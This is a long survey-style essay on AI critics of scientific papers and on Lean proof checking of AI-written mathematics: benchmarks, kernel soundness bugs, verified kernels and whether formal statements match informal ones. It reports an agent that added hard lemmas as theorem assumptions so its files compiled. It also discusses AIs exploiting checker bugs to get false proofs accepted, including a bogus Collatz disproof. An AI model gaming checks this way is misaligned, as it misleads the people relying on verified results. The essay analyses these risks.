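A critic can fail by missing an error or by raising a false alarm about something correct. Misses are easier to count because researchers can plant errors in a paper and see how many the critic finds. But if the critic objects to a passage they left alone, it may have raised a false alarm or found a mistake that was already in the paper. As *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) points out, only an expert can tell which, so most studies don't count false alarms.

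*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real errors rather than planted ones. Its benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, found 21% of them, and only 6% of its objections matched a known error. Son and colleagues counted every other objection as false, which could be too harsh, although their case studies gave little reason to think so.

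A year later, Jayaram and colleagues reported that PAT found 90% of 29 errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, while the underlying model found 55% when prompted once. These figures overstate the progress since o3 because the 29 errors were all in equations or proofs, where o3 had already found 63% within four attempts, and because the newer test accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. Jayaram and colleagues didn't report how many false alarms PAT raised on these papers.

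In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured how often an AI critic raises false objections and how often it misses real errors. They used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, then ran a second pass to remove false alarms. One paper, for example, had described a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million. The researchers checked 316 objections from 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83%. In a separate test, the system found 60% of 90 planted errors.

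Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The researchers judged 86 of them potentially substantive, which is 27% of all the objections and close to GiveWell's later estimate of 30% useful. So a critic can be right most of the time even when most of its objections aren't worth an expert's time. The 60 papers may also make the system look better than it is, because the researchers chose only papers in which it had already flagged a potentially substantive mistake.

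Critics also differ in what they overlook. Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through various models and two commercial review tools. The best model, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, which supports the earlier point that a critic that overlooks different errors is more useful than another copy of the best one.

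The seven errors that nobody caught were all omissions. In one paper Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of what they had registered in advance. A careful referee would ask whether the researchers had tried several analyses and published the one that worked, but none of the systems raised the question.

| Study and critic | Known errors found | Objections confirmed as real |
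|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, o3 | 21% of 91 | 6%, counting all unmatched objections as false |
| Bianchi and colleagues, GPT-5 with a filter | 60% of 90 | 83% of 316 |
| Biswas and colleagues, AAAI-26 system | 64% of 783 | not measured |
| Jayaram and colleagues, PAT | 90% of 29 | not measured |
| Litvak, GPT-5.5 | 71% of 100 | not measured |

You can't rank the systems from this table, because the errors differ too much. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* warns that when one language model plants the errors and another looks for them, the errors may be the kind that language models tend to notice.

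In mathematics, an AI critic can sometimes prove that a theorem is false by giving a counterexample. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes a study that used GPT-6.1 Sol to look for explicit counterexamples to the main theorems of recent papers. After a further step to verify the counterexamples, the study reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only two of 137 papers (1.5%) from the following two months. Gehrunger thinks the rate probably fell because authors had begun to run such checks themselves. He also mentions the less comfortable possibility that more of the recent work is partly AI-generated and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in it.

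Some mathematicians report hardly any false alarms. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas he knew. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in a proof in his own 2023 paper, in a section he had long had doubts about. The check didn't measure how many errors the AI missed in the other papers.

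### When the experts' answers were wrong

People can discover their own errors through AI even when they didn't ask it for criticism. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, along with the physicists' solutions, to test how well AI could solve them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less.

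The researchers at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every such case, which brought its score to 49 out of 50. Astra's role was to produce answers, but those answers also served as criticism because they gave the experts a reason to recheck particular calculations.

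Having an AI solve the same problem as an expert and comparing their answers costs under $3 a problem. It produces few objections to review, because an expert only has to look where the two answers differ. It can't reveal an error that the expert and the AI share. It also requires answers precise enough to compare, such as numbers. Repeating a calculation won't settle a disagreement between physicists about whether an approximation is reasonable.

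### Whether AI critics only add

Tao argued for AI critics on the grounds that a red team's findings are cumulative, so an extra critic can only help. False alarms are the obvious problem. In November 2026, a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of them. The first objection was to a claim that simulations match observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and the AI's proposed correction relied too heavily on a calibration that the field generally avoids. Durrett complained that people were spending their time fixing the AI's errors when the AI was supposed to be fixing theirs.

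A few examples show who has to spend time on the false ones among the 872, but not how many there are. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 produced about 51 comments per paper for 30 cents. GiveWell's researchers spent about four minutes on each criticism, and at that rate the comments on one paper would take over three hours to read. An author who asked for comments can stop reading at any time, but a scientist whose paper appears on a public list of errors can't ignore it as easily.

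The best reply is to make critics provide evidence that is quick to check, such as a counterexample, a calculation someone can rerun, or a quotation from the passage that contradicts the claim. That works well for proofs and arithmetic, but it wouldn't have helped GiveWell much with the objection about muddy floodwater, because checking it means reading the literature.

Authors may also change things that were fine. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports a randomized experiment on 31,020 manuscripts in which AI feedback raised the share that authors revised within a month by 12.55% relative to a control group, but more revisions don't necessarily mean better papers. People don't seem to follow AI comments automatically, since the reviewers at ICLR didn't act on more than four fifths of the AI's suggestions. Jayaram and colleagues worry that authors will use AI to fix the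 obvious faults in weak papers, which will make it harder for reviewers to tell those papers from strong ones.

The most serious objection is that the AI review may replace a human one. AAAI-26 kept all its human reviewers, but conferences are under pressure to save reviewers' time. Submissions to ICML doubled from 12,107 in 2025 to 24,371 in 2026. Jayaram and colleagues discuss having AI write two of a paper's four reviews. Some reviewers already submit AI-written reviews. The same paper cites an estimate by the AI-detection company Pangram that 21% of reviews at ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated, against the conference's rules.

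Defenders can fairly answer that human reviews are erratic too, and that a good AI review may be better than one by a tired person outside their field. But half the reviewers at AAAI-26 said the AI overlooked things a person would have caught. If they were right, replacing people would mean missing some of those things. It would also leave fewer people to judge the AI's objections. And two AI reviews that agree may share the same mistake. Idrissi (2026), a mathematician, describes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* how he asks two or three models to attack a promising argument before he reads it critically himself. He finds that their objections often save him time, but he doesn't count their agreement as independent confirmation.

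Conferences can protect some of that independence by having people submit their reviews before they see the AI's, as Jayaram and colleagues propose for AI systems that act as reviewers. This would keep reviewers from relying on the AI's review to find faults, but it wouldn't stop them from privately asking a chatbot to write their entire review.

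## Proof assistants as checkers of AI-made mathematics

A person has to decide whether an AI critic's objection to a paper is right, and a paper that draws no objections may still be wrong. Proof assistants avoid both difficulties, at least for mathematics written in a formal language, whether a professor, an amateur or a language model wrote the proof. A single proof assistant, Lean, checked much of the AI-made mathematics of 2026.

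### How Lean checks a proof

This is a complete proof in Lean:

```lean
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
  | 0     => rfl
  | n + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_plus n)
```

The first line states that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. Obvious as this looks, it needs a proof because Lean defines addition by two rules about the second number: a + 0 is a, and a + (n + 1) is one more than a + n. The first rule gives n + 0 = n immediately, but proving 0 + n = n takes induction. The second line proves the case n = 0, where `rfl` means that both sides are the same once Lean computes them. The third line proves the case n + 1 by taking the result for n and adding one to both sides.

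Lean translates these lines into a proof term, a single expression containing every inference. In type theory, Lean's logic, each statement is a type, like "whole number" or "list" in a programming language, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and accepts the theorem if that type matches the statement. If the statement in the first line were 1 + n = n, Lean would reject the second line, because 1 + 0 equals 1, not 0.

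Only the proof assistant's kernel has to be right, because the software that searches for proofs, and any AI that uses it, can only submit proof terms for the kernel to check. Mistakes by the software or the AI waste time but shouldn't get a false theorem accepted.

Proofs also depend on axioms, which the kernel takes as given. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three, one of which makes any two statements equal if each implies the other. Anyone can add more, so a careful reader has Lean list the axioms behind a theorem. The list also shows unfinished work. A contributor who can't yet prove a step can write `sorry` in its place. Lean will accept the file with a warning, but a special axiom will appear in the list for every theorem that relies on the gap.

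Lean can export proof terms to a file so that other programs can recheck them. The main such program is nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

### An AI agent working with Lean

An AI agent usually starts by writing a draft with `sorry` in place of each missing proof. It compiles the draft and edits it using the error messages, which give the line that failed and what remains to be proved there. It repeats this until no errors or gaps remain. Repeated attempts are much safer when a kernel checks them than when a set of software tests does.

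*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) describes the formalization of a theorem about the steady states of a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Ilin kept a public record of every prompt. Gemini DeepThink wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, which Ilin checked by hand. Claude Code then translated it into Lean, leaving about 25 gaps. It estimated that filling them would take "multiple months", but the work took ten days.

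For difficult lemmas, Claude Code sent the statement to Aristotle, an AI system that specialises in proving theorems in Lean. Of 220 submissions, Aristotle proved 111, disproved 28, returned proofs with gaps for 66 and failed on 15. The disproofs were useful too, because they stopped the agent from continuing to try to prove false statements.

Ilin wrote no Lean code. He sent 229 prompts, spent about 50 hours supervising, and paid $200 for a subscription, although the same computing at metered prices would have cost about $6,300. The supervision was necessary because Claude Code tended to add hard lemmas to the theorem's assumptions instead of proving them. Each addition weakened the theorem, but the file still compiled and the number of gaps stayed low. After four days the theorem had 42 assumptions, compared with 12 in the final version.

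The kernel accepted the proof because a theorem with unnecessary assumptions is still a theorem. Ilin told the agent that an admitted gap was better than an unnecessary assumption, and later had it review its own work as a hostile referee. An agent trying to get a file accepted may change what it is proving, so somebody has to keep checking that the statement is still the intended one.

The same loop works for software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof that a compiler is correct, which Opus 4.6 produced in about 96 hours with little human help. The researcher who worked with it had taken several months to write a comparable proof by hand. In June 2026, Tao reported a similar speedup in his number theory project, where tasks that had taken volunteers weeks now took AI hours.

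### Collaborating without checking each other's work

Before AI could do any of this, mathematicians wanted proof assistants so that they could work with strangers. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to help improve a known theorem in the comments on his blog. Dozens of people joined in, and together they succeeded within months. Hartnett recounts in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that 15 more of these Polymath projects followed over the next decade. The best known started from Yitang Zhang's proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, and reduced that distance to 246 in about a year.

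More participants also meant more mistakes. Tao, who led some of the projects, said in his Stanford keynote that running one was basically a full-time job. A moderator read hundreds of comments, checked the contributions by hand and gently persuaded people that their answers were wrong. The projects gradually stopped because this work didn't scale.

In November 2023 Tao tried again with Lean doing the checking. He and three colleagues had just proved a conjecture about sets of numbers whose sums overlap unusually often, and he invited volunteers to help formalize the proof. He divided it into lemmas of about five lines each and let people claim them in a chat group. Someone finished one task 46 minutes after he posted it. The project took three weeks, and Hartnett reports that by the end Tao was writing little Lean code and mostly looking for tasks for other people.

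The Equational Theories Project, which Tao announced in September 2024, was far bigger. Its goal was to determine which laws of algebra imply which others. For example, the commutative law, x + y = y + x, doesn't imply the associative law, (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). Rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample, if "x + y" means whichever of x and y wins. The order of x and y doesn't affect which one wins, so the operation is commutative. But (rock + paper) + scissors is scissors, while rock + (paper + scissors) is rock.

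There are 4,694 laws that use the operation up to four times, which gives about 22 million possible implications. Volunteers first used simple Python scripts to look for small counterexamples like the one above. Within days they had settled more than 99% of the implications. Next they used automated theorem provers, programs that search for a proof without human help, and people worked on what was left.

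After a month, 238 implications were still open, or about one in 90,000. The number fell to 138 by late November and about 30 by the new year, and by the end of March the volunteers had been stuck on the last four for several weeks. People spent almost all their time on the cases that easier methods couldn't settle. Baez, who had called the project "a colossal waste of time", later admitted that one of the constructions it produced was new to him.

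A blue team can include unreliable members, whether human volunteers or AI systems, because Lean checks their proofs. If one of them submits a wrong proof of a lemma, Lean rejects it and the lemma still has to be proved. But the projects still need someone who can break up the problem and state the pieces correctly. Tao described cases in which an AI reported a counterexample to a lemma, and the project's members then had to work out how they had misstated it.

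He also found that AI agents are hard to work with when given a whole paper. They divide the argument differently from everyone else, or prove the same fact several times where a person would write one general lemma. Lean still accepts these proofs because they are correct.

### What AI formalized in 2026

Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, wrote a guest post for Tao's blog in October 2026 on whether mathematicians should trust Lean. In the post, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal version of the Kepler proof took about 20 years of human work and came to roughly 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The proof was 13 million lines long, about five times the size of Mathlib, the library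 of formal mathematics that more than 700 people have built since 2017.

Line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI-written proofs are often longer than necessary. When the company Math Inc. formalized a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, its system wrote about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000. Even so, nobody had formalized mathematics nearly this fast before.

A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups followed in October. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages across many publications. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. Formalization also served as a line-by-line review of the published proof, and the agents found errors, most of them minor,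 in arguments that specialists had relied on for decades.

AI now also formalizes results almost as soon as it finds them. On 8 September OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Its 10,000 agents found the result, and Quanta Magazine reported that the accompanying Lean proof gave mathematicians confidence in it. Lean also played a major role in a competing project by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). The following month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof was in Lean a day later, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

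That proof was part of a release of 722 papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three, all without Lean code, because of a sign error. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses the release in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Three retractions are too few to credit Lean for the pattern. If Lean made no difference and the retractions were independent, there would still be about a one in six chance that all three papers lacked Lean code.

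Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He ran the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files, but his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Smaller submissions often fail at this step for simpler reasons, and Rute (2025) noted on the Lean community's chat forum that many AI-written proofs from outsiders don't compile at all.

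### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026 the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody, including Kumar, had found a number for which this fails. His proof, produced with AI assistance, contained no `sorry`, and both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

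A week later, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The kernel skipped a check on one part of an unusual kind of definition. By putting something invalid there, a user could get the kernel to accept a contradiction, from which anything follows. On 28 July another researcher, Kiran Gopinathan, reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers posted a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day.

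Nanoda made the check that the official kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug meant that it didn't verify a name elsewhere in the proof. Someone had found and fixed that bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, so only people with an older copy were exposed. Kumar's proof used both faults by hiding from the official kernel something that the old nanoda would accept.

Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, another Lean developer, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find faults like these.

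De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because it had taken two separate bugs to get past two programs. That is fair, but the checkers were not equally independent. A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, could not have helped, because its code for these definitions was translated from the official kernel and had the same bug.

A few weeks later, both main checkers accepted another bogus proof. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's release notes from 21 August, lists several new faults that could lead to a contradiction. Nanoda caught the exploits for one fault, which OpenAI's internal models had found, but accepted a bogus proof based on another. Although lean4lean had been no use in July, it might have caught this error, because the developers believed it didn't have that bug.

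Some faults lie outside the kernel. While testing an AI code reviewer, the security company Trail of Bits found that a low-level text function gave one answer in Lean's logic and another when compiled and run. The company used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* points out that anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have noticed a fourth one, which amounts to trusting the compiler. The danger was in trusting the blue tick on the screen, since Lean's other safeguards were working.

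Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found this sort of bug in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, so Lean is not unusual in this respect. The bugs also did not discredit type theory. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's and, with some additional axioms, back again. De Moura classed the Collatz bug as a programming mistake, which developers can fix without giving up the underlying mathematics.

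### Kernels that come with a proof

Since the bugs were in the checkers' code, one remedy was to prove the code correct. After an earlier attempt was too slow, Breitner directed Claude as it wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof that the kernel can never accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians do.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the new kernel, con-leche, is also faster than the official one and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Its proof covers the algorithm but not the compiler that turns the code into a running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to be in Rust's compiler too. Since October, Lean has come with four extra kernels,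 and one command checks a proof with all of them.

This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checks the proof that con-leche is sound. In principle, a bug in the official kernel could have let through a faulty proof about con-leche. But Claude would have to have hit on such a bug while working under close supervision on something else, and con-leche would also have to have a serious fault. That is much less likely to lead to a false theorem than the bugs con-leche rules out.

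### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The new kernels soon had a serious test. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take about 197 days.

Lean users had checked Alpöge's proof by the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did so, using four tests that Buzzard had published eight days earlier. The first was whether the formal statement was right. The zeta function is closely connected to how the prime numbers are spread out, and the hypothesis is that every input where the function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from the well-understood cases −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib already contained a definition that experts had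 vetted, so the proof didn't have to supply its own.

The users then compiled the code, and dozens of them got the same exported file. To make sure it proved Mathlib's statement and not just a similar-looking one, they wrote a small separate file containing only that statement, and two independent tools matched it against Alpöge's theorem. They then ran the exported proof through several kernels. The export contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the 17 million lines could interfere with the programs checking it.

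Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the checks he ran with Claude Code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the theorem depended only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda took 28 minutes to accept the proof on a large machine, and con-leche took just over three minutes. The unpacked export was large, at 62 gigabytes, but a university department could easily handle it.

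The log also shows that a kernel can fail to accept a proof without finding an error in it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean did not check the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition it used, but a newer version of con-leche accepted it. Lean4lean stopped on five of the 175,187 files when it reached its limit on computing steps, then accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

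The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof. They had good reason to, since a false proof would have had to pass checks by kernels with different authors and code, including one that comes with a proof of its own soundness. None of the checks had required anyone to understand the proof's ideas, and the communities said they looked forward to mathematicians explaining them.

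### Whether AI will keep finding gaps

The Lean developers see the bugs of 2026 as a brief spike. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls very few serious bugs over many years, then a rush when AI became good at finding them. AI also helps the developers, as OpenAI lent them a security-focused AI that found more bugs for them to fix. People can also run many more kernels than before. An online collection now has 36 checkers, and to fool a careful user, an attacker would need a single proof that exploits a bug in every checker the user runs.

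But Kumar's proof shows why adding checkers may help less than expected. Checkers with unrelated faults will rarely miss the same ordinary mistake, but someone could deliberately search for a false proof that all of them accept. AI can do this search far more easily than a person can.

The risk therefore depends on what the AI producing the proof is trying to do. An AI that is simply confused about a lemma is very unlikely to stumble on the exact malformed definition needed to trigger a bug. The bug behind the Collatz disproof, for instance, could be reached only through metaprogramming, which means writing code that builds Lean definitions directly instead of typing them in the usual way. An AI under pressure to get a proof accepted by any means might search for such a bug. Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to, though he has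 seen publicity stunts made to look that way. This is reassuring about current agents, but he could only have seen attempts that someone noticed.

Some people proposed restricting metaprogramming. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could still write the compiled files directly or tamper with the computer's memory, and the kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from. The people checking the Riemann proof worked from an inert export for the same reason.

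Verified kernels are the strongest answer to the pessimists because they rule out a whole class of mistakes, rather than leaving people to find them one by one. Very large projects remain a problem. De Moura mentions one Lean project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running independent kernels won't scale to them. His team is working on a more compact export format and on rechecking only what has changed. Until that work is ready, the largest AI-written proofs will be the hardest to check a second time.

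## Whether a formal statement says what was meant

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. People who put it this way assume that the natural numbers start at 1. In Lean they start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Klowden and Tao warn that an AI that missed this convention could produce a certified proof that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Lean's kernel would correctly accept the proof, because the statement in the file, which allows zeros and so differs from Fermat's, is false.

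Statement fidelity is whether a formal statement, with all the definitions it relies on, means what the informal question meant. The kernel checks only validity, which is whether the proof establishes the statement in the file. Neither makes a result important, since you can faithfully state and prove even 89 × 97 = 8,633 in Lean.

Some mistranslations are easy to catch. Buzzard's post on Xena includes a short Lean version of Fermat's theorem that contains the zero mistake. The statement compiles but can't be proved, so anyone who tried to prove it would soon have to re-examine it. The mistake would help only someone trying to disprove the theorem. People usually notice errors that make a statement harder to prove, but errors that make it easier can survive into the finished proof. The assumptions that Claude Code kept adding to Ilin's plasma theorem made it easier to prove.

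### Fetzer's argument that no program can settle the question

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a mathematical proof about a program can't guarantee what a physical computer will do. In Kallel and El Louadi's account of his argument, a proof only relates formal objects to one another, and a computer is not a formal object. They apply the same reasoning to mathematics, where a proof can't guarantee that a formal statement matches the question as mathematicians understand it, because that question lies outside the formal system.

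A program can't check on its own that a formal statement S captures an informal question Q. It can compare S only with something formal, so somebody first has to write a formal version of Q, called S′. The program may then prove that S and S′ are equivalent, but this doesn't show that S′ captures Q. A third version would have the same problem, so at some point somebody has to read a formal statement and judge whether it means what people meant.

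Kallel and El Louadi conclude that machines can't check fidelity even in principle, and that the final judgement has to be human. The first claim is true of kernels, but the argument doesn't establish the second. A language model can read a conjecture in ordinary prose and its Lean version, and give an opinion on whether they match. Like an expert's opinion, it isn't a proof. The regress shows that the last step is a judgement, but it doesn't show who can make it well.

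Whether to trust an AI reader therefore depends on its error rate and on whether it shares misunderstandings with the AI that wrote the statement. The error rate is hard to measure because researchers score AI translations against collections of statements that people have already paired with formal versions, and these collections contain mistakes. The Chinese journalist 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”*, mentions an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including statements with counterexamples and theorems that were only vacuously true. All of this material had passed Lean's checks.

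Other kinds of evidence depend less on anyone's reading. You can test a formal definition or statement on cases where you know the answer, such as *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 for Fermat's Last Theorem. You can also have several people formalize the question separately, then try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. A slip in one version would usually make the proof fail, though they could all have made the same mistake.

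Sutherland did something similar for the Riemann hypothesis. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how he connected the result to two statements, due to Robin and Lagarias, that are equivalent to the hypothesis but don't mention the zeta function or its zeros. Robin's statement limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be, for every whole number above 5,040. A reader who doesn't trust Lean's definition of the zeta function can check a statement about divisors instead.

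Sometimes a proof is evidence that the formal statement is right. Axiom Math's formal classification of the finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. He thinks by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If the file had described one sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would then be false and impossible to prove. A proof wouldn't rule out an error that made the theorem too easy, such as an entry broad enough to cover every simple group.

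So the regress rules out certainty but leaves room for strong evidence. Mathematicians working on paper never had certainty about this either, partly because the informal question can itself be unclear. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, give the example of Euler's formula, which says that a polyhedron's number of corners minus its number of edges plus its number of faces equals 2. For a cube with a cubical hole sealed inside it, the result is 4. Mathematicians took another hundred years to settle which solids the formula was about.

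### How much there is to read

For its ten results of August 2026, OpenAI put the theorem statements in twelve short files, separate from the proofs. Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements. Someone who trusts the kernel therefore needs to read only the statements, about a quarter of one percent of the code. The statement that caused the most trouble, for Connes's rigidity conjecture, is 223 lines long, which Kallel and El Louadi call an afternoon's work for the right reader.

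Finding the right reader is the hard part. The twelve files contain 38 theorem statements and 218 definitions of their own. The files on Ramsey numbers and non-sofic groups have only three definitions each, but the one on spherical codes has 60 and the Connes file has 22. Many people have checked and used the definitions in Mathlib, but a reader has to compare a definition written for one file with the standard one. For the Connes file, this takes a specialist in von Neumann algebras who reads Lean fluently and is willing to spend days on another organisation's claim.

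Kallel and El Louadi blame OpenAI for not using library definitions, but they don't report how many of the 218 had a counterpart in Mathlib, and some may not have. Buzzard points out that Mathlib still lacks most of the sporadic groups, and that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, currently needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Long lists of private definitions are partly a result of AI working in areas of mathematics that Mathlib doesn't yet cover.

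OpenAI's records list all ten results as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human expert had checked the statements, though they concede that someone may have read them without recording it. In May, by contrast, five mathematicians had published a readable version of OpenAI's unit distance counterexample on the day it was announced.

A referee who works through a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and would probably notice if they were the wrong ones. If a kernel checks the lines instead, somebody has to check separately that the statement says what was meant.

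### Six kinds of mismatch

Kallel and El Louadi list six ways a formal statement can differ from the intended question, so that readers know what to look for. Two of their examples come from Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which was careful and unhurried work.

One possible mismatch is in the order of "for every" and "there is". Hales proved that packed spheres fill at most a fraction π/√18 + *c*/*r* of a ball of radius *r*, where π/√18 is about 74%. In 2017 a reader named Scharf noticed that the formal statement allowed a different constant *c* for each packing, although the intended theorem had one constant for all of them. The mechanical check had not revealed this. The difference mattered little, because for any one packing *c*/*r* approaches zero as the ball grows, so the 74% limit follows either way.

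A formal statement can also differ from what was meant because someone deliberately replaced the question with a more convenient one. The Kepler conjecture is about density in infinite space, which mathematicians define as a limit. Hales's project formalized a statement about finite containers and derived the usual version from it informally. Hales said so openly, and this is legitimate, but someone has to check the informal step.

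Home-made definitions, like the 218 in OpenAI's files, are a third source of mismatch. They can also make the statement cover fewer cases than the question, which is a fourth. Connes's conjecture involves property (T), a condition on how a group can act on Hilbert spaces, which are usually infinite-dimensional. Lean sorts its types into levels called universes to avoid paradoxes, and OpenAI's definition considers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. Kallel and El Louadi treat this as something an expert has to settle, not as an error. The restriction should be harmless here, because if a countable group violates property (T) on some huge Hilbert space, it also does so on a smaller one inside it, which has a copy in the lowest universe. The kernel doesn't check for this restriction, and judging whether it matters takes some knowledge of the subject.

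For results about computation, the definition of a computer matters too. OpenAI's result is that the closest vector problem, which underlies some encryption designed to resist quantum computers, is hard in a technical sense. The file defines its own version of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and of NP. If either definition is wrong, the theorem may not be about hardness as other people understand it.

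In the sixth kind, the statement includes the right condition and the proof shows that some object meets it, but that object may not be the one people had in mind. This is a real danger when a theorem is about a particular thing, such as one company's encryption program. Kallel and El Louadi also put the Connes dispute in this category, but that example is less convincing.

Mismatches can be much cruder than these. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 rather than the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, so this mainly misleads readers who assume it does. In September, mathematicians had also disputed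 whether the formal statement of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result matched the informal one. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, that result was about a fluid with an added outside force, which experts expect to be much easier than the Millennium Prize problem.

### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

Mathematicians can build an algebra called the group von Neumann algebra from any countable group, and different groups can produce the same algebra. The smallest example uses the two-digit binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11. If you add them in the usual way and drop any overflow, you need four copies of 01 to get back to 00. If you add without carrying, two copies of any number give 00. The two kinds of addition therefore define different groups, with identical algebras.

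In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that different groups can't share the same algebra if they meet two conditions. One is property (T). The other, called ICC, is that the group is infinite and every element *x* except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements *gxg*⁻¹ for each *g* in the group. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample, an infinite family of different groups that meet both conditions and share one algebra. It came with about 37,000 lines of Lean.

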